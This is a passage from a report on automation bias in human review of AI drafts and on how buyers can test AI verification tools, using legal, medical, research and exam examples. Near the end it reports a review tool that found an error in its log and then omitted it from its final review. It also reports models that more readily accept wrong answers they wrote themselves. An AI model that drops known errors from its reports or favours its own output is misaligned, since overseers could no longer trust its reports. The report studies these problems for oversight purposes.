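| 20 physicians | 4 wrong drafts among 18 | 25% to 35% |
| 203 peer reviewers | 10 major errors in a paper | About 33% |
| 522 peer reviewers | 9 major errors in a paper | 29% |

A trial in Pakistan measured how much missed errors in AI advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of them received ChatGPT advice that they were free to ignore, with errors planted in three cases. Their scores, after adjustment, were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. If the errors affected only those three cases, the average loss on each was about 28 points.

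Expertise helps, but how much depends on the task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Fluent explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help lay people on average whenever the AI is right more than 62% of the time. A tool can therefore raise average accuracy while making its errors harder to catch. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to it more.

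In education, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and lay people wrong AI suggestions about tutoring decisions. When the suggestions came with highlighted passages and written reasoning, tutors made the wrong decision 72% of the time and lay people 84%. With the reasoning alone, the figures were 75% and 80%, which is not a significant difference. Some participants would have been wrong without the AI too.

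Review works much better when the reviewer already knows the facts. The healthcare dictation review *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said, but a lawyer reading an AI summary of an unfamiliar case has to read the case to check it.

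### Why reviewers miss errors

Even legal experts can mistake polished writing for sound law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had AI models draft judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. The drafts by Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 looked professional, and the exam jury at first took them to be legally valid, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

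People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In Xu's study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. *Man and machine* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges' decisions showed anchoring.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

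A reviewer who has found no errors in 50 citations may tire and pay less attention to the next one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military that attributes this kind of complacency to how people divide their attention. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians and found that they checked about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less of the text, while those who had encountered errors checked more.

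But reviewers don't always miss rare errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI for reading lung tissue was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 of those 120. Tests with planted errors can't show how much rarity matters for text, because usually a fifth to a half of their items are wrong.

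Reviewers sometimes check the wording instead of the source. In Biro's study, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, which is at most nine physicians per draft. At least 13 failed to fix each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. Editing feels like checking, but a person can improve every sentence without asking whether it is true. The lawyer in *Farris* edited for six hours and still filed three false quotations.

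A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports reading the cases cited by legal AI tools and finding that some did not support the tools' claims. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers accept a gap in the reasoning when they assume the missing step was too obvious to state.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

This design is meant to prevent anchoring, and Xu's results suggest that it helps. Its effect on final accuracy is less clear. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either order.

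Forming an answer before reading the AI's takes time. This may be a minute for an essay mark, but for a brief it could mean doing most of the research. A lawyer could instead write down the expected rule and outcome before opening the draft, which would take less time but wouldn't catch an invented quotation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that methods which make users think first reduce over-reliance, but that users rate them worse.

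### Showing evidence instead of an explanation

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test of this design. Paid raters checked single sentences from Gemini's answers, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

Showing raters only search results and quoted passages raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did no harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments had no detectable effect in either case.

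With practice, raters stopped benefiting from evidence on the hard sentences. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the full explanation with its verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. A firm should therefore test its review screen again after its staff have used it for a while.

Jain and colleagues also tried saving raters' time by accepting the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was high. Only 15% of the sentences then needed human raters, and overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But the published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences no person saw.

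### Checking a random sample in depth

If a brief contains 60 claims, three of them wrong, and a reviewer fully checks 12 chosen at random, the chance of missing all three errors is (48 × 47 × 46) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about 51%. The reviewer saves 80% of the checking time and has a roughly even chance of finding any of the errors.

Reviewers can sample the claims in a generated document, so *From Process to Evidence* goes too far when it argues that statistical methods don't apply because the document is one particular piece of writing. Sampling is still a poor way to clear a single brief, but it is more useful for monitoring. An office that checks 200 random claims from a month's work and finds six errors can estimate its error rate at 3%, with a likely range of about 1% to 6%.

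### Using two independent reviewers

If two reviewers each independently find a third of the errors, together they find 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. As with AI checkers, the second reviewer adds much less if both miss the same errors. A second reviewer also doubles the labour and may add false alarms.

In the DeepMind study, taking the majority verdict of about 5.5 raters per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, at more than five times the cost. With only two reviewers, someone still has to settle disagreements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit in which an AI agent and a human each checked 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human, so comparing their results exposed mistakes that either would have left in if working alone.

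### The time budget of one document

Suppose a lawyer would need eight hours to research and write a brief with 60 claims. If prompting an AI for a draft and correcting it take half an hour each, the lawyer can spend up to seven hours checking the draft, or seven minutes per claim, before using AI takes longer than writing the brief unaided.

Jain's raters used a search engine to check single sentences, at a rate of 13 to 25 an hour, or 2.4 to 4.6 minutes each. Reading enough of a court decision to confirm its holding will often take longer.

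| Minutes per claim | Checking time | Total with AI draft | Compared with eight hours unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2 h 24 min | 3 h 24 min | Saves 4 h 36 min |
| 4.6 | 4 h 36 min | 5 h 36 min | Saves 2 h 24 min |
| 7 | 7 h | 8 h | No difference |
| 10 | 10 h | 11 h | Loses 3 h |

A second reviewer who checks everything lowers the break-even point to 3.5 minutes per claim. With a single reviewer, spending two hours searching for authorities that the draft left out would lower it to 5 minutes. *From Process to Evidence* holds that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. An independent search for the leading cases would find some omissions in less time, but the lawyer can't know how many remain.

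Measured time savings on short texts are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians at NYU about 20 seconds per reply. Drafts could sometimes add editing work, according to a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Reading drafts that nobody needs also takes time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received.

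Professionals can also spend less time checking AI answers by using AI for tasks that are quick to check. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. Judges with training specific to the tool used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. In districts with a typical share of these judges, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is only weak evidence that the judges caught the AI's errors, because an error leads to an appeal only if a litigant notices it and can afford to appeal.

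## What a verification tool must show before it is used

A lawyer with 60 claims to check would save hours if a tool could pick out the few that need a close reading. Vendors usually offer a single accuracy figure as proof, but a tool that misses every error can still have high accuracy when most claims are sound. A buyer can learn more from seven tests, run on the kind of documents the tool will check.

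### 1. Define the unit and the error

The unit is whatever the tool passes or flags, such as a citation, a sentence, a proof step, a mark or a whole document. Error rates for different units are not comparable. For example, a legal brief makes many claims, so a low error rate per claim can still leave an error in many briefs.

A measured error rate can depend as much on the definition of an error as on the tool. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which one hallucination detector, run on the same 100 clinical notes, gave a rate of 35.2% under one definition and 9.1% under another. In another study it cites, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

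A buyer should write down what counts as an error before seeing any results. For legal citations, the buyer has to decide whether a correct statement of law counts as an error if the cited court never decided the point. Two people should then label the same items separately. If they agree on only 80%, the buyer can't use their labels to tell whether a tool is right 95% of the time.

Omissions need their own definition. According to the same paper, models that reviewed a text with planted defects caught inserted items six to seven times more often than omitted ones. One explanation is that a reviewer can only look for a missing item it can name. A buyer can supply a list of what each document must contain, such as the controlling authorities, or accept that the tool does not check for omissions.

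### 2. Collect natural errors from the intended work

Planted errors can be much easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the test needs errors from real work. A law firm can collect these by having people check every claim in drafts from the model its lawyers use. Published corrections and successful exam appeals are easier to gather, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed.

The number of errors in a test limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If a tool misses each error independently with probability m, its chance of catching all the errors in a test with 300 is (1 − m)^300, which is about 5% when m is 1%. A tool that catches all 300 therefore has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, when a tool misses no errors, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of errors in the test.

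| Known errors, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) | Claims to check to find that many, if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100,000 |

One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The limit is also higher if many of the errors are copies of one another, because the tool will tend to catch or miss them together.

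A vendor might instead check 300 claims that the tool has passed and find no errors. This is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that fewer than about 1% of the passed claims are wrong. If 1% of all claims were wrong before the tool checked them, it may have caught very few errors.

### 3. Compare the tool with a trivial baseline

Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are wrong, and a tool has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong claims and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. It judges 9,495 claims correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A program that passes every claim has an accuracy of 99% but catches no errors, so accuracy is a misleading measure when errors are rare.

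The tool flags 585 claims and finds 90 errors. Flagging the same number at random would find about six, so the tool does better than chance. A harder test is to compare it with free or cheap checks that do part of the same job. For citations, these are a database lookup and a text search for each quotation. For a detector that reads a model's activations, the comparison should include a simple program that looks only at the wording, since the *PARALLAX* results suggest that wording explains some detectors' success.

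Some products show a relevance score beside each answer, which users could mistake for a check of its correctness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 737 questions requiring written answers. The correlation between an answer's relevance to the question and its correctness was 0.08, so a relevance score would identify wrong answers little better than chance.

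### 4. Measure recall by error type and the false-alarm rate

A single recall figure can hide a type of error that the tool hardly ever finds. In Manrique and colleagues' study, the models answered without internet access and cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions. Of these, 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. A tool that only looks up whether a provision exists could find at most about 3% of the faulty citations, even with perfect recall on the type it covers. (GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, and a legal team that checked a sample agreed with it on whether an answer contained a bad citation 91% of the time.)

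Tools that review research papers also detect some kinds of error better than others. When Fang and colleagues compared their review tool with others, the best of the others found 27% of altered conclusions but only 9% of altered findings.

Each type of error needs its own test sample. If a tool catches 27 of 30 errors of one type, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could be from about 74% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate precisely because correct claims are plentiful. If the tool flags 50 of 1,000 correct claims, the true rate is likely between roughly 4% and 6.5%.

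A tool's precision depends on the share of errors in the material it checks (the base rate), so a vendor's precision figure applies only to material with the same base rate as the vendor's test. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their excerpts from real briefs to balance the test, not to match real filings. The table shows results for a tool with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on 10,000 claims at different base rates. The middle two base rates are the rates at which two ChatGPT models produced false citations in that study.

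| Share of claims wrong | Errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1.23% (mid-2024 GPT-4o) | 111 | 494 | 18% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 591 | 467 | 56% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 375 | 86% |

A tool with a precision of 15% may still be worth using. At three minutes per claim, checking the 585 flagged claims takes about 29 hours and finds 90 errors. Checking all 10,000 takes 500 hours and finds at most 100. The main drawbacks are that ten errors remain in claims nobody reads, and that staff may stop taking flags seriously when five out of six are false.

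### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A tool's average recall can also be misleading when one AI model checks another. Suppose 5% of a writing model's claims are wrong and the checker misses 20% of errors on average. If the checker misses the writing model's errors at that same rate, 1% of all claims are undetected errors (5% × 20%). But if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker might miss 60% of the writing model's errors, which raises the figure to 3%.

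Models share errors much more often than chance would produce. Manrique and colleagues asked models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. But the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if the models had erred independently. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user can't tell which model to believe.

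Other studies found shared errors outside law:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77. The study puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors in estimating quantities had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme items. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.
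- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

How often two models give the same wrong answer varies so much that a buyer has to measure it for each pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on graduate-level science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the pair.

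All these figures describe models answering questions, not checking one another's answers. A model may recognise a mistake in someone else's reasoning that it would have made itself. Direct tests of checking still support the same conclusion. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers known to be wrong, all to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it itself.

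Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy rises when a system keeps only the answers a checker accepts. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 76 of the right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 76 of the 84 accepted answers (90%) are right, a gain of about 10 points. If the checker accepts 16 of the wrong answers instead of 8, the gain is less than 3 points. In the experiments, models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in a different model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family.

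Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews of 30 software files and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, did no better than a same-model review.

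A buyer should ask which model a checking tool runs on, and prefer a strong model from a different family than the one that writes the drafts. The tool's recall, the share of errors it catches, should be measured on errors the drafting model made. If the tool misses 60 of 100 such errors, its recall for that buyer is 40%, even if the vendor reports 80% on other material.

### When a tool should abstain

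A tool should abstain when it lacks the evidence for a verdict, for example when it can't open a cited decision or find a proof of a step. Reporting "correct" would hide the fact that nobody has checked.

A tool may also have the evidence and still be unsure. The best policy then depends on how much loss its mistakes would cause. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, M the loss from missing an error, F the loss from rejecting a correct claim and H the loss from asking a person. Passing the claim has an expected loss of p × M, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. The tool should refer the claim to a person when H is lower than both.

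Suppose a missed error causes 500 minutes of work, wrongly rejecting a correct claim causes 50, and a human check takes 5. The tool should pass a claim if its probability of being wrong is below 1% (5/500), reject it if the probability is above 90% (1 − 5/50), and otherwise refer it to a person. If a missed error causes ten times as much work, the tool should pass only claims with a probability below 0.1%. These thresholds work only if the tool's probabilities are accurate, so the buyer has to test them. For example, of the claims to which the tool gives a 1% chance of being wrong, about one in 100 should be wrong.

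The results must also include abstentions. Suppose a tool receives 500 citations, of which 20 are wrong, and abstains on 200 that include 15 of the errors. It catches four of the remaining five. A vendor could report 80% recall by leaving out the abstentions, but the tool caught only four of the 20 errors, and a person would have to check all 200 abstentions to be sure of finding the 15 errors among them.

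### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some tools come with a statistical guarantee, such as "misses at most 10% of errors". *Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can provide such a guarantee for any tool that scores how suspicious each claim looks.

Suppose a buyer has 99 known errors from the kind of work the tool will check. The buyer sorts the tool's scores for these errors from lowest to highest and sets the cut-off at the tenth lowest, so the tool flags every claim that scores at least that high. The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 gaps, including the ones below the lowest score and above the highest. A new error from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps. The tool misses it only if it falls in one of the ten gaps below the cut-off, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

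With n known errors and an allowed miss rate α, the cut-off is the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 known errors. The proof does not depend on how the tool works.

The guarantee assumes that new errors resemble the old ones. If the office switches to another writing model or starts a new kind of case, the guarantee no longer holds. It also applies only to the average across all errors. If misgrounded claims make up a fifth of the errors and invented cases make up the rest, a tool that catches every invented case but misses half of the misgrounded claims misses only 10% of errors overall.

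The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the buyer might have collected. With any one set, the true miss rate could easily be from 5% to 16%. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. A tool that gives random scores would satisfy it by flagging about 90% of all claims. A buyer should treat the guarantee as a sound way to set a cut-off, but still measure the false-alarm rate and the recall for each type of error.

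### 5. Test new material and new versions

The test should include documents written after the model's training ended, so that the model can't have seen them in training. The buyer should keep some of these documents private. Once a vendor has seen the test items and adjusted the tool to them, the buyer needs new ones.

A good result applies only to the version tested. Some models' scores on the spacecraft statute changed within a month with no announced update. A vendor contract can fix the model version or require notice of any change, and the buyer can rerun the same test after each change.

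The two runs need to be compared item by item. Suppose the old and new versions have the same overall recall, each catching 270 of 300 errors, but the new version catches 20 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught. If the 20 new misses are all misstated holdings and the 20 new catches are all wrong page numbers, the update has made the tool worse for a law firm.

### 6. Test people with and without the tool

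A verification tool should be judged by how many errors remain after people have used it. Suppose reviewers working alone find a third of the errors, as the peer reviewers in older trials did. With a tool that flags 90% of the errors, they accept 70% of the correct flags and find a tenth of the errors the tool missed. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64% of the errors. But if frequent false alarms lead the reviewers to accept only 30% of the correct flags, they catch 28%, which is less than they find without the tool.

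A buyer can test whether the tool helps reviewers by randomly assigning documents to be reviewed with or without it, then counting the errors left in, the correct passages made wrong and the time taken. The trial needs about 130 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors found from 33% to 50%, and more if the errors cluster in a few documents.

At a natural error rate of 1%, the trial needs 13,000 claims per group. Most offices will have to add errors collected earlier to make a smaller trial possible. Reviewers who see an error in one of every ten claims will probably be more alert than in ordinary work, so the trial may make the combination of reviewer and tool look better than it is.

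### 7. Keep checking after release

After release, somebody should check a random sample of the claims that the tool passes, because nobody else will look at them. In the example of 10,000 claims, ten of the 9,415 that the tool passes are wrong, or about 0.1%. At that rate, a monthly sample of 200 passed claims would contain two or more errors only about once in four years, so finding two in one month is a good reason to stop and investigate. Finding none is only weak evidence that the miss rate hasn't risen, because most monthly samples would contain no errors even if it had doubled.

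The share of claims flagged is a warning sign that is easier to track. If it suddenly falls from 6% to 2%, the writing model may have improved, or the checker may have stopped opening its sources. A buyer can use the logs to find out which happened. Fang and colleagues found that their reviewer sometimes identified an error in its log and then left it out of the final review, so a buyer should insist on access to the logs.

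### A court filing, a research paper and an exam

The same test needs different materials in each field:

| | Court filing | Research paper | Graded exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A claim with its citation | A claim, figure or step | The mark for one answer |
| Source of natural errors | Full checks of AI drafts | Authors' corrections and full checks of some papers | Answers that experienced examiners marked independently |
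| Trivial baseline | Citation lookup and text search | Comparing the same number wherever it appears | Giving every answer the average mark |

When a tool checks a court filing, its most serious error is usually missing a misstatement of law that the result depends on. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided the same spring. The lawyer in *Dec* also filed hallucinated citations, but they were few, appeared in a routine section on the standard of review and did not affect the merits. The Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer, who had accepted responsibility.

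A lawyer checking a draft loses a few minutes to a false alarm, so the cut-off for flagging a claim should be low, and recall on misgrounded claims matters most. When a judge uses the same tool on other people's filings, a false alarm could become an accusation of misconduct. The judge should have someone confirm each flag before ordering the lawyer who made the filing to explain it.

The most serious error in a research paper is one that overturns the main result, because other researchers may build on that result. Recall for each type of error matters here too. Alharbi planted both mismatched numbers and overstated claims, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim to surpass all of them. A tool that catches every mismatched number but no overstated claims could have respectable overall recall and still pass a paper whose conclusion is false.

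In a graded exam, false alarms can be the most harmful errors. If an AI grader wrongly marks down 5% of correct answers, a student who answers all 20 questions correctly has a 64% chance of losing marks (1 − 0.95^20). The grader's precision can still be high: if 40% of answers are wrong and it finds 90% of them, 92% of the answers it marks down are actually wrong. The harm is greatest near a grade boundary, or when the same students repeatedly lose marks because they use an unusual method. A person should therefore confirm any deduction that would lower a student's grade. Students rarely appeal marks that are too high, so examiners also need to check a sample of the answers the grader accepts.

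### Rules in force

For American lawyers, the main guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory, and each state and court sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate can use it to summarise many long contracts without reading them all. The opinion doesn't give a sample size, so the figures for 30 or 300 errors are a useful supplement.

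The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review AI output, including its citations, and correct misstatements of law and failures to cite controlling authority. A tool's high recall does not remove this duty. Bobb notes that neither *Farris* nor *Dec* required a finding of bad faith, so an honest belief that the tool had checked everything would not have protected either lawyer.

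The United States has no federal evidence rule specifically about AI output. An expert witness who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool is reliable. But Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by requiring similar proof of reliability when a party offers AI output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided on 7 May not to recommend action on it for now. Some commenters thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. The committee revised the draft so that it would ordinarily require an expert, and kept it for further study.

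LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

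The draft is still useful to a buyer. In the accompanying note, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists what a judge would consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and what records it keeps. Validation studies that show a low error rate could also help establish reliability when nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A vendor that can't answer these questions would also struggle to pass the seven tests.

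In science, journals and conferences set their own rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, including text from AI, and tells them to disclose how they used it. The organisers of ICLR, a large AI conference, treat hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and announced in November 2025 that they would reject without review any paper containing them. Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged contained a non-existent reference, so a policy like this needs a person to confirm each case.

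The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but an amendment postponed the relevant ones from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Systems that evaluate what students have learned are also high-risk. Developers will have to manage each system's risks, keep logs, state its accuracy in the instructions and monitor it after release. They will also have to design it so that people can oversee it, taking into account the tendency to trust its output too much.

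The Act does not set a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate. Its high-risk category for justice covers tools that courts use, so a tool that a law firm uses to check its own briefs would normally fall outside it. The Act also makes exceptions for systems with a limited role. Its introductory text gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's past marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern. An AI system that assigns the marks itself would normally be high-risk.
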